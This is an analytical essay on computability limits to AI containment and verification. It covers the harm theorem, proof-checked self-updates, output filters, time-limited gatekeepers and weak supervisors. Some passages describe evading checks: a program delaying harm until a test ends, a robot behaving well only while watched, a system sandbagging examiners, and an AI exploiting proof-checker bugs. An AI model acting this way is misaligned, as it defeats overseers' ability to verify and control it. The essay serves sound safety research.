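A gatekeeper that accepts proofs must also check that they prove the right statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. His version replaces an exact equation with a subtraction that rounds negative results up to zero, so the primes 3 and 3 count as an answer for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six checks he ran. A gatekeeper that mistook this statement for the real conjecture would have cleared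 the Goldbach program without justification.

### Whether anyone could recognise a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also use computability theory to argue that we "may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They take Rice's theorem to imply that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary program displays superintelligence.

Rice's theorem covers only behavioural properties, and Fox argues that intelligence is not one, because it also depends on speed. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question, and thinks people would rate its intelligence lower even if the answers were impressive. He makes a similar point about containment, which on his definition forbids leaks during the computation as well as in the output. He concludes that it remains an open question whether either property is decidable.

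Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle them, but a property can be undecidable for other reasons. The HaltHarm construction, which he does not discuss, shows that containment is undecidable. A program that harmlessly runs T on I and then publishes a secret is contained, even in his sense, if and only if T runs forever on I.

Something similar works for intelligence. Suppose that Q is a superintelligent program. We write a new program that reads a question and runs T on I for as many steps as the question has letters. If T has not stopped by then, the program answers as Q would, and if T has stopped, it answers "banana". The delay is tiny, so speed is not an issue. If T never stops, the new program is as good as Q. If T stops after a million steps, the new program gives a useless answer to every question of a million letters or more. Anyone who could always tell whether such a program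 is superintelligent could therefore solve the halting problem. (Pérez-Acle uses the same device for programs that must answer every request.)

But this works only if a superintelligent program has to do well on questions of every length. A program that brilliantly answers questions of up to a million letters would count as superintelligent by any ordinary standard. If the standard is a fixed set of tasks with a time limit, examiners can set the tasks and mark the answers. A system might still deceive them by deliberately doing badly, but computability theory has no bearing on that problem.

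### The comparison with busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment would be in practice with a puzzle about very small Turing machines. A busy beaver is a machine that leaves the most non-blank symbols on its tape, among all machines with *n* internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. No algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it is a busy beaver. A working method exists for any particular *n*, but the methods must grow more complex without limit as *n* increases.

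When the paper appeared in 2021, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only up to four states. The best five-state machine, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols and stops after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines behaved so irregularly that nobody had proved they run forever. The record for six states was more than 10^36534 steps.

In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case by proving that the 1989 machine is the champion, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. The participants wrote several programs that each recognise one kind of endless behaviour, and dealt individually with a handful of machines that none of the programs could handle. Undecidability did not prevent this, because there are only finitely many five-state machines. But confirming the champion took 35 years,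 even though each machine's complete rules fit on a postcard.

If harm means performing one agreed operation, detecting it is as hard, in the technical sense, as identifying busy beavers. Both problems are equivalent to the halting problem, so a solution to either would yield a solution to the other. Alfonseca and colleagues, however, think it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence for harm is the harder problem "from a computability point of view".

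They may be right in the everyday sense, but the comparison is weak evidence that they are. A busy beaver is the most extreme machine of its size, and the machines that took longest to prove things about were the hardest cases among about 17 trillion. A superintelligence would be one particular program, and we can tell little from its size alone about how hard it would be to predict. Train-control software is vastly larger than any five-state machine, yet engineers can verify it because they wrote it to be verifiable.

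### Related results about ethical machines

The halting problem was used to show limits on machine ethics before the 2021 paper. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, responded to proposals to program rules such as the Geneva Conventions into weapons. Starting from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about whom to save, they constructed an admittedly artificial situation in which a robot has two choices. One is clearly better morally, but the robot provably cannot compute which. This limit applies to the robot itself, however good its principles, whereas the harm theorem applies to an inspector trying to predict what a machine will do.

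*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) appeared in April 2021, three months after the containment paper was published in a journal. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) generalised this work a year later. It considers robots that repeat a cycle of sensing, computing and acting for ever. Every cycle finishes within a fixed time, so the robot never hangs, but this doesn't avoid the halting problem.

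Suppose that a robot standing idle breaks no laws. We can then build a robot that stands idle while it simulates program T on input I, a few steps per cycle, and starts to behave illegally if T ever stops. This robot is law-abiding if and only if T runs forever on I. An algorithm that could tell from any robot's program whether the robot is law-abiding would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The proof assumes that idling first never makes illegal conduct legal, which seems safe.

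Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a verifier that tests the robot for a while before reaching a verdict. They describe a robot that can see the verdict and then breaks the rules if the verifier approves it and keeps them if the verifier does not. This is a mathematical version of Bostrom's worry that a confined system would behave well as long as people were watching. The argument depends on the robot learning the verdict, which real testers might be able to prevent.

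They conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", components meant to stop a robot from acting unethically as it operates. This goes too far, because the theorems concern certifying a robot's entire future behaviour. A governor that examines one proposed action at a time needs a good rule for judging actions, but it doesn't have to predict everything the robot will do later.

### The theorem and the headline

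The Max Planck Society announced the 2021 paper under the headline "We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines". The paper's title partly supports this headline, since it states without qualification that superintelligence cannot be contained. The abstract claims only that "total containment is, in principle, impossible". The headline omits "total" and "in principle", and it replaces containment with control, a much broader idea.

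The proof does not depend on intelligence, so if it showed that people could not control superintelligent machines, it would also show that they could not control laptops. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that we cannot prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. Yet people use phones every day and are confident, for practical purposes, that they are not in one of the troublesome cases. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they concede that computability theory "cannot answer this question".

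The theorem implies that for every checker there is some program that it gets wrong or never finishes judging, and which program that is can depend on the checker. For the headline to be true, a single program, the superintelligence, would have to defeat every checker and every other means of control.

One could argue from the theorem to the headline. A superintelligence that knew which checker it faced could use the checker's own text to write a program that the checker misjudges, much as the proof of the halting theorem does. Intelligence would then matter, because ordinary programs are rarely misjudged by accident, whereas a hostile author could write one for that purpose. But a checker that rejects every program it cannot confirm is safe would reject that one too. To support the headline, someone would have to show that rejecting so many programs is impractical, or that the system could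 get around the checker altogether, and the theorem proves neither.

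## The objection that builders choose which programs to run

In February 2021, a month after the containment paper came out in a journal, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a reply based on the point that nobody has to run a program just because it exists. The theorem is about a checker that must judge every possible program, whereas engineers study the particular programs they intend to run and can write them so that people can analyse them.

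The press coverage had alarmed CSER. If the paper had shown that nobody can build complex AI without unintended consequences, funders would have reason to abandon formal verification and AI safety research as hopeless.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

CSER draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, the lack of a general harm checker does not stop an engineer from proving something about one program.

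Addition makes the point more sharply, because the method that proves harm undecidable would also show that nobody can check addition. Take any Turing machine T and input I, and write this program:

```
Add(a, b):
    run T on I for a steps
    if T has stopped by then, return a + b + 1
    otherwise, return a + b
```

For any program T and input I, one can write a program that adds every pair of numbers correctly if and only if T runs forever on I. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program adds correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. People still trust pocket calculators, because their makers needed only one program that adds and a reason to believe that it does, not a way to sort all possible programs.

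For the addition circuit in a computer, the reason can be a short proof. A simple circuit adds column by column, as children do on paper. Each column takes in three bits (one from each number and a carry) and outputs two (a digit and a new carry). Three bits have only eight combinations, so anyone can check them all for a single column. If every column is right and passes its carry to the next, the whole sum is right, however many columns there are. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of 64-bit numbers, far too many to test, but the proof covers them all.

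CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. No single program literally fits that description, and programs whose outcome nobody can currently predict, such as the Goldbach program, are easy to write. CSER's claim that engineers almost never run into such programs in their work is easier to defend.

Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark about the man with paper, pencil and rubber, and CSER uses the same remark to argue against them. A person with a pencil could carry out any program, but we hardly call people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for what they choose to compute. This supports the earlier point that a system able to run every program won't necessarily do so. The comparison is less reassuring about safety, since nobody can prove that a given person will never hurt anyone. CSER answers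 that programmers can design programs to be predictable, whereas nobody designed humans that way.

That answer fits programs that people write by hand. The developers of a present-day language model write the code that trains and runs it, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and nobody chose those numbers to be easy to analyse. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. Its reply removes a supposed mathematical obstacle to proving a particular superintelligence safe, but the prospects of finding such a proof for a trained system are much less encouraging.

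### Whether restricted programs would be too weak

Alfonseca and colleagues had already answered this objection by claiming that restricted programs are too weak for the tasks people want done. They argue that a superintelligence's builders would have to write it in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm), equip it with powerful sensors and give it the state of the world as input.

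None of those features rules out a proof. Python is Turing-complete, but an engineer can write column-by-column addition in Python and prove the code correct. Rich inputs don't prevent a proof either. Suppose the last line of a medical pump's program orders the smaller of the dose requested by the rest of the software and a fixed limit. The program then never orders more than the limit, whatever the sensors report and however complicated the rest of the software is.

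A better version of their argument would start from the tasks the system is given. A system that helps with an epidemic would probably have to write and run new programs, such as simulations of how the disease spreads. Even these programs rarely need the full generality of a universal machine. A simulation that covers a year repeats its daily update 365 times and stops, and people who need the answer by a deadline have no use for a program that might run forever. CSER similarly doubts that a system that kept executing arbitrary programs should be called superintelligent, since a clever system would pick routines that are likely to finish and to help.

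The restriction may still greatly limit capability. Nobody has written by hand a program that converses as well as a trained network. If superintelligence also has to come from training, builders may have to choose between a capable system that they can't analyse and a transparent one that can't do the job. One way around this is to leave the network opaque and get the assurance from safeguards built around it.

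### Building from parts that always finish

Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite list of components that have some desired property and ways to combine them that preserve it. Any system that builders assemble from this list then has the property too. Infinitely many systems can be assembled this way, so builders need not be limited to very simple ones.

Choosing which programs to run works well for ensuring that they halt. Most neural networks consist of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, whatever the inputs are. A network of a hundred such layers finishes after a hundred million. Training changes the learned numbers but not the number of multiplications. A network of fixed depth therefore halts on every input,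 even if nobody understands what it computes.

Harmlessness is harder to preserve, because harmless parts can form a harmful whole. For example, one component might list the people who are away from home, and another might publish whatever it receives. Someone would have to prove that each permitted way of combining parts keeps the result harmless, and Melo and colleagues offer no such proofs.

For acceptable behaviour they rely on the judge introduced earlier, here called J, and use it as an output filter:

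```
Filtered(input):
    output = the network's answer to input
    if J accepts (input, output), return output
    otherwise, return a substitute that J accepts
```

The system outputs only what the judge approves, whatever the network does. The proof requires only that the network and the judge always finish and that an acceptable substitute exists for every input. Nobody has to verify the network, which could even be hostile.

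Melo and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. The network might output 1.3, which is not a valid probability. A function that replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1 turns this into 1, so the final output is always a valid probability. The output can still be 1 for a picture of a dog, because the filter guarantees only the property the judge tests.

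The judge therefore remains the hard part. To tell whether a piece of medical advice is dangerous, a judge needs much of the knowledge that made the network useful. Developers currently train such judges from examples. Melo and colleagues say that the closest thing to their design is Constitutional Classifiers, trained filters that block harmful text from a language model, and they note that learned filters lack provable guarantees. If the judge is wrong, the proof gives little assurance, and Melo and colleagues note that the same construction can yield a provably misaligned system.

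The substitute can be a problem too. A chatbot can nearly always decline to answer, but a self-driving car at speed may have no neutral option, since braking, swerving and carrying on could each hurt someone.

### What a loop changes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, a program runs the network again on the lengthened text, stopping when the network produces a token that marks the end. Nothing ensures that the network will ever produce this token, so developers also cap the number of steps. An agent adds an outer loop, in which a program passes the model's output to tools such as a code interpreter, feeds back the results and continues until the model indicates that the task is done. Researchers made a reasoning model called s1 reason for longer by suppressing the signal that would have ended its reasoning and adding the word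 "Wait".

Each run of the network still finishes, but the loop as a whole may not. Similarly, a Turing machine has a finite table of rules and can look up each rule quickly. The halting problem is undecidable because the machine applies the table repeatedly to an unlimited tape. In an agent, the network can serve as the table and the stored files as the tape. With enough storage, a suitable network in a loop can run any program, so a filter that waits for the final answer might wait forever.

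Melo and colleagues would add a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps, or a built-in parameter that drives the model into a final state after a certain number of iterations. They suggest having only about 32 final states, so that specialists can examine each one. They also propose a reward that shrinks with time, until the penalty for continuing outweighs the reward for any task. They present this as another guarantee of halting, but it is much weaker than a counter, which stops the system whatever its goals. The time penalty works only if the system really pursues the reward as written, and ensuring that is an alignment problem.

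A counter also doesn't protect anyone while the agent is running. Agents send messages and execute commands as they go, so one with a limit of a thousand steps can cause harm on the third. The filter would have to judge every action before it takes effect, taking into account what earlier actions had set up. Melo and colleagues accept that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

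### Systems that rewrite themselves

This all assumes that the program stays as its builders chose it. An AI that improved itself would replace its own code, and its builders would not choose the second version or any later one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such self-modification brings the undecidability back.

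He represents self-modification by an update rule, a computable function that takes the text of any program and returns the text of its next version. His theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status the same. The theorem needs some conditions:

- Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
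- At least one safe program, Q, has an unsafe successor.

The proof is another reduction. Given T and I, we write a program that first runs T on I and then behaves like Q. If T stops, the program behaves like Q, so the update turns it from safe to unsafe. If T never stops, the program never answers and is unsafe both before and after the update. Anyone who could always tell whether the update changes the program's safety could therefore tell whether T stops.

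Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can determine whether the next version of a program will be safe, even if people already know that the current version is. This doesn't follow, because in the programs that the proof constructs, it is uncertain whether the current version is safe. Anyone who knew that it was safe would also know that T stops, and hence that the next version is unsafe.

One of his examples contradicts the inference. In that example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update rule produces a program that answers only the input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always prints "unsafe" is correct for all of these successors.

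A different update rule does give him the result he wants. Imagine a program that answers each question *n* with a harmless 1 if T has stopped on I within *n* steps, and with a harmless 0 if it hasn't. This program is safe whatever T does. The update rule turns it into a new version that, on question *n*, computes the old program's answers to all questions up to *n* and does harm if any of them is 1. The new version is safe if and only if T never stops. So for some update rules, no algorithm can always determine whether a safe program will stay safe.

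However, the theorem again quantifies over all programs. A project with one system and one proposed update has only one question to answer, which may be easy. But self-modification lets the system produce new questions indefinitely, and the builders can't settle them all beforehand.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, which one counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy grants that people can fully verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe. He studies self-improving superintelligence because it is the worst case, and a solution for the worst case would cover the easier ones. But if the worst case has no solution, a superintelligence that can't freely rewrite itself may still be controllable. Yampolskiy predicts, but does not prove,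 that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the worst case.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues against relying on machines that always finish. He accepts that the safety of any one finite machine is decidable, at least by exhaustive search. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether it holds on all finite machines. If T stops, the complete record of its run is finite, but it may be of any size. Deciding whether any finite structure contains such a record therefore means deciding whether T stops. Gumbau Mezquita thinks that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for all finite machines, since nobody knows what it will turn into.

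Builders don't need a method that works for every specification. The proof about addition covers circuits of every width, though no algorithm could find such a proof in every case where the claim is true. Builders could also forbid the system from spreading to hardware they haven't examined. The objection hardly applies to the output filter, which doesn't verify the network. As long as the system can't rewrite the filter, the filter applies the same test, with the same flaws, to the hundredth version's outputs as to the first's.

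### Updates that come with proofs

Builders could let a system replace itself only when the new version comes with a proof that it is safe. A fixed checking program would install the new version if the proof is valid and otherwise keep the old one. If the first version is safe and the checker never accepts an invalid proof, every later version is safe, so nobody has to predict which updates the system will propose.

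Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem "simply does not apply" if builders limit updates to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though the system then loses some capacity to improve. He thinks the logical difficulty remains if the system is stopped after each change until the new version is proved safe, even though this keeps unchecked versions from running. However, the checker doesn't have to decide every case. Undecidability implies that some safe updates will have no proof, so the system may get stuck, but it doesn't imply that an unsafe update will get through.

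The Riemann hypothesis provides a worked example. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias published a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. Write H for the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every *n*, the divisors of *n* add up to no more than

H + e^H × ln(H)

For *n* = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the expression comes to about 28.32, so the inequality only just holds. Now suppose that a system proposes to run this program:

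```
for n = 2, 3, 4, ...
    if the divisors of n add up to more than H + e^H × ln(H), do harm
```

A careful checker would have had to refuse this program until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers had used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. This check guards against misleading statements like the one Karazoupis wrote for Goldbach's conjecture.

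To get its program approved, the system could now submit Alpöge's proof, a proof of Lagarias's theorem and a proof that the code tests the inequality correctly. The code needs its own proof because e^H and ln(H) have endless decimals. A program that rounded them carelessly might wrongly conclude that the inequality fails, and do harm even though the hypothesis is true.

The hypothesis took 167 years to prove, but a builder who wanted a safe program could have deleted the words "do harm" at any time. Choosing a program that one can already verify is usually far easier than determining whether a program someone else chose is safe.

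### Supervisors simpler than the systems they check

Gumbau Mezquita's remaining argument concerns using one AI to supervise another. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system sees only part of what the system does, so the system can misbehave unseen. If the supervisor is strong enough to see everything, it is itself a general, self-modifying AI and needs its own supervisor. Adding more levels repeats the problem, since the AI at the top of any finite chain has no supervisor. He applies this argument to proposals such as AI safety via debate, in which AI systems help people oversee stronger systems.

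The argument assumes that a weak supervisor can only watch how a system behaves on a limited set of inputs. A system could behave well on those and badly on all the others. But a proof checker checks a proof that covers every input, as the eight-case argument does for addition. The theorem also assumes that the strong supervisors rewrite themselves, but builders can leave a supervisor's code unchanged.

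Alpöge's proof shows how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check one. Finding it took one of the most capable AI systems in existence. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read and passed 250,000 pages. Yet nanoda, an independently written checker that applies the rules of logic one step at a time, accepted the full Lean proof in about 28 minutes, according to the log that the mathematician Sutherland (2026) kept in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

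The checker does have to be correct. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that every Lean proof must pass a small trusted component called the kernel, and that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such components during 2026. Some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the required proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and a public comparison now lists 36. Breitner created one that is itself formally verified.

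Even a verified checker relies on a logic that people have to take on trust, because by Gödel's theorem no consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The chain of supervisors therefore still has an unsupervised top, but it can be a small program and a familiar logic instead of an even more powerful AI.

A proof checker can supervise only what someone has stated exactly. Mathlib already contained an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has written a comparable statement of "this version will harm no one". Without one, the supervisor has to be a person or another AI that can judge harm, which makes Gumbau Mezquita's question of who checks the supervisor much harder to answer.

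## What time limits and refusals to judge can secure

Abstention is a checker's refusal to approve a program that it cannot show to be either safe or unsafe. Abstaining lets the checker stay sound, but it also means rejecting some harmless programs. For example, a proof checker that guards a system's updates refuses every program that comes without a valid proof of safety.

Pérez-Acle studies how much a gatekeeper can achieve in this way. His gatekeeper may read a program's code and run it in isolation for any length of time, but it must back every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check.

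### What finite evidence can confirm

He considers three rules for a program. It must never perform a forbidden operation, which he pictures as opening a safe. It must publish the same output whichever of two values a secret has. It must eventually answer every request.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
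| Publish the same thing whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, it does so after a finite number of steps. Anyone can run the program for that many steps and see the safe open, so every violation can be detected by watching for long enough.

No kind of evidence can confirm every safe program without also confirming some unsafe ones. For example, HaltHarm opens the safe only if a Turing machine T stops on an input I, so evidence that HaltHarm is safe would also be evidence that T never stops on I. If such evidence existed for every safe program, we could solve the halting problem by running T on I while searching for the evidence, because eventually either T would stop or the search would succeed. But the halting problem can't be solved. Many safe programs are still easy to clear, such as those with no instruction for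 opening the safe.

Secrets are harder to protect because even a leak may be impossible to confirm in finitely many steps. Suppose a program publishes a 0 at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs T on I and publishes a 0 only if T stops. If T never stops, the program leaks the secret, because it publishes something in one case and nothing in the other. To confirm the leak, we would have to confirm that T will never stop and isn't just slow. Pérez-Acle assumes that the observer can't measure time. If the observer had an exact clock, any difference in timing would count as a leak and would show up after finitely many steps.

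Watching a program can't establish whether it follows the rule about answering, because it may answer one request but not the next, and if it hasn't answered yet, it may still do so.

Pérez-Acle also proves a general version for rules about visible behaviour. Evidence can confirm that every compliant program complies only if, for each one, a finite record of its behaviour proves compliance regardless of what it does later. He therefore advises requiring a visible action, such as calling an audit routine before writing any data. This is good advice for procedures, but it doesn't help much with containment. A program can call the audit routine and then do harm, and "never harm anyone" can't be restated as a requirement to do something once.

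### A safe program that the rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle calls a finite procedure for checking evidence a rulebook. For any sound rulebook about opening the safe, he shows how to write a safe program that it never approves:

```
Omitted():
    search for evidence that the rulebook accepts as showing Omitted is safe
    if the search succeeds, open the safe
```

A standard theorem allows a program to refer to its own text in this way. If the rulebook accepted any evidence that Omitted is safe, Omitted would find that evidence and open the safe, and the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. A sound rulebook never does that, so Omitted searches forever and the safe stays closed. Omitted is therefore a safe program that the rulebook never approves.

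Omitted consists of the rulebook's checking procedure and a short wrapper, so a rulebook of *n* bits leaves out a safe program of about *n* bits. If the rulebook is short enough to read, the program it leaves out is too. Pérez-Acle built the program for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added between 938 and 949 characters.

We have just proved that Omitted is safe, assuming that the rulebook is sound, so we could add it to the rulebook as an exception. The enlarged rulebook would leave out another safe program, and however many exceptions we add, infinitely many safe programs remain outside. But Omitted only searches forever, so excluding it is no practical loss. We learn the length of one omitted program from this result, but not how useful the rest are.

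### What a time limit changes

If every program must stop after T steps, a gatekeeper can decide whether a program opens the safe by running it in a sandbox for T steps. No always-correct checker can be much faster on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Such a program's text hardly grows with T, since it only has to state the limit, and a 90-digit number fits on two lines. Checking even a short program can therefore take an enormous number of steps.

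Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the whole limit was right every time, and the other seven were always wrong. Those seven included gatekeepers that ran the program for half the limit, searched its text for the forbidden operation, tossed a coin or always gave the same verdict. Always permitting is a worse failure than always forbidding, because the opposing program then opens the safe. The program written to defeat a gatekeeper that always forbids does nothing, so the only mistake is a needless refusal.

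A machine with limited memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, which limits how long a program must run to show whether it ever opens the safe. With 300 bits of memory, less than 38 bytes, a machine has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90, so running the program for that many steps would be enough. At a billion steps per second, this would take about 6 × 10^73 years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

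Pérez-Acle concludes that "finite does not mean feasible". His theorem shows this for a checker that must be right about every program given a limit of 2^300 steps, but not for programs limited to 300 bits of memory. The program that forces the long computation must run a copy of the checker, which may need far more than 300 bits. For programs confined to *m* bits, he proves only that an always-correct checker needs about *m* bits of memory itself, minus an allowance that grows with the length of the checker's code. With *m* = 300, the allowance would reduce this bound to nothing. The argument therefore doesn't establish that no checker is fast on all 300-bit programs, though most complexity theorists would expect that to be true.

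Neither bound applies to a checker that may abstain. It can give up after a second, or it can require a proof and do nothing but check it, which is how a small proof checker can supervise a much larger system.

### What a gatekeeper has to admit

A gatekeeper doesn't have to sort every program correctly. If it must always reach a verdict, it needs only a decidable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Pérez-Acle also proves that if the gatekeeper may keep programs waiting indefinitely, the list doesn't have to be decidable, as long as the gatekeeper can eventually confirm each program on it.

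The proof is short. If there is a suitable list, the gatekeeper admits the programs on it. Conversely, the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form a suitable list. The hard part is therefore deciding which programs the gatekeeper must admit.

Linux, for example, lets users add small programs to the core of the operating system through a mechanism called eBPF. A verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. This is tolerable because nobody has to accept a program exactly as its author first wrote it.

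Letting the gatekeeper refuse some safe programs is not enough. Suppose users can tag any program as urgent, and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program with the tag but may refuse those without it. Judging the tagged programs is then as hard as judging all programs, so no list works. Tossing coins doesn't help either. If a randomised gatekeeper has any chance of admitting a program, some finite sequence of tosses leads it to do so, and a gatekeeper without coins could find that sequence by trying every finite sequence.

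A usable list can still leave out many safe machines. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine of a simple type with three, four or five states. His crudest list admitted only machines that contain no forbidden operation. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but it covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. For secrecy, a list of machines that publish nothing covered 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. Machines this small can be classified exactly, so these omissions come from the crudeness of the lists, not from undecidability.

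### Random programs and hostile ones

To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran them with time limits from 4 to 4,096 steps and compared each verdict with the program's true status, which he established by other means, for instance by showing that the program had stopped or was repeating itself.

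Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of these opened the safe almost immediately. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none.

Longer tests did not fix the errors about secrecy. With every limit from 64 steps upwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so one run had always published more of the sequence when the test stopped.

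The results probably make checking look somewhat easier than it is. Pérez-Acle didn't count errors on programs whose true status he couldn't establish, and those are the programs most likely to defeat a test.

Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives a general reason why random programs are easy to judge. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) explains their result as showing that long running times are rare among programs that stop. A random program that has run for a long time will therefore probably run forever.

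How rare the hard cases are also depends on how one counts programs. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, describe Turing machines whose tape ends on one side. In most of these machines, the head soon runs off that end, so a simple method can decide halting for nearly all of them. The argument fails if the tape is endless in both directions.

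Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, makes the same point with an invented language called SpaciousC++. A program in this language runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Anyone can convert a C++ program by adding spaces, so the language is as powerful as C++. Yet a checker can judge nearly every program correctly just by counting spaces. Its success rate doesn't measure how well it would judge the programs people actually write.

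A hostile author can write a program that delays the forbidden operation until the test is over. One of Pérez-Acle's own templates counts down from a number *d* and performs the operation at step 2*d* + 3. If the test lasts 4,096 steps, a countdown from 2,047 delays the operation until step 4,097. This takes no great intelligence, and an author who doesn't know the time limit can choose a very large *d*. The results for the 2.2 million random programs show that a short test is good at catching accidents, but containment is mainly concerned with programs that a superintelligence would write itself.

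### Whether some errors are unavoidable

Alfonseca and colleagues consider an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate unavoidable, but those errors could all be needless refusals. Their remark appears in the 2021 version of the paper but not in the 2016 preprint. They support it by citing work on approximate solutions to uncomputable problems, which are one way to make progress despite the theorem.

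Another method comes from Valmari, who considers halting testers that answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and are always right when they answer "yes" or "no". Replacing every "I don't know" with "no" produces a tester that always answers "yes" or "no", and whose only errors are wrong "no" answers. Similarly, if a harm checker's definite answers are always right and we forbid every program for which it answers "I don't know", its rate of missed harm is zero.

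The words "arbitrarily small" are doubtful too, if the error rate includes needless refusals. Valmari applies an earlier result by Nancy Lynch, about ways of numbering programs, to languages in which a program can carry a block of arbitrary data. For each such language, the share of programs a tester fails to judge has a fixed minimum above zero, which holds for every tester once it has to deal with sufficiently long programs. In SpaciousC++, by contrast, a tester's designer can make this share as small as they like. So whether the total error rate has a floor depends on the language, but the rate of missed harm can be zero in all of them.

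Zero here means zero violations of the specification. If the specification forbids only opening valve 4, a sound checker may approve a program that scalds someone by opening valve 5. The checker may also contain a bug or run on faulty hardware. Some risk will remain in any real system, but builders face the same risk when they check a decidable property, such as whether a circuit adds correctly.

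### Whether a trusted system can match people

An argument by Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, seems to make abstention much more costly. They prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time, using these definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
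- It is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest case, a system A always answers, and its task is to say whether programs finish. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that asks A about itself:

```
Godel_program():
    if A answers that Godel_program finishes, loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If A answered that the program finishes, the answer would be false, so a safe A never gives that answer, and the program therefore finishes. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this by the same reasoning. People can thus solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI.

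The proof is valid, but its terms are misleading. "Safe" means truthful, so a system that accurately explained how to make a nerve agent would count as safe. "AGI" means a system with no gaps, so failing a single contrived problem disqualifies it. People would fail the same test. Suppose a program loops forever if a mathematician called Alice says that it will finish, and otherwise finishes. If Alice is always right, she can't say that it will finish. Her colleagues can prove that it will, assuming that she is always right, but we wouldn't conclude from this that Alice reasons below human level.

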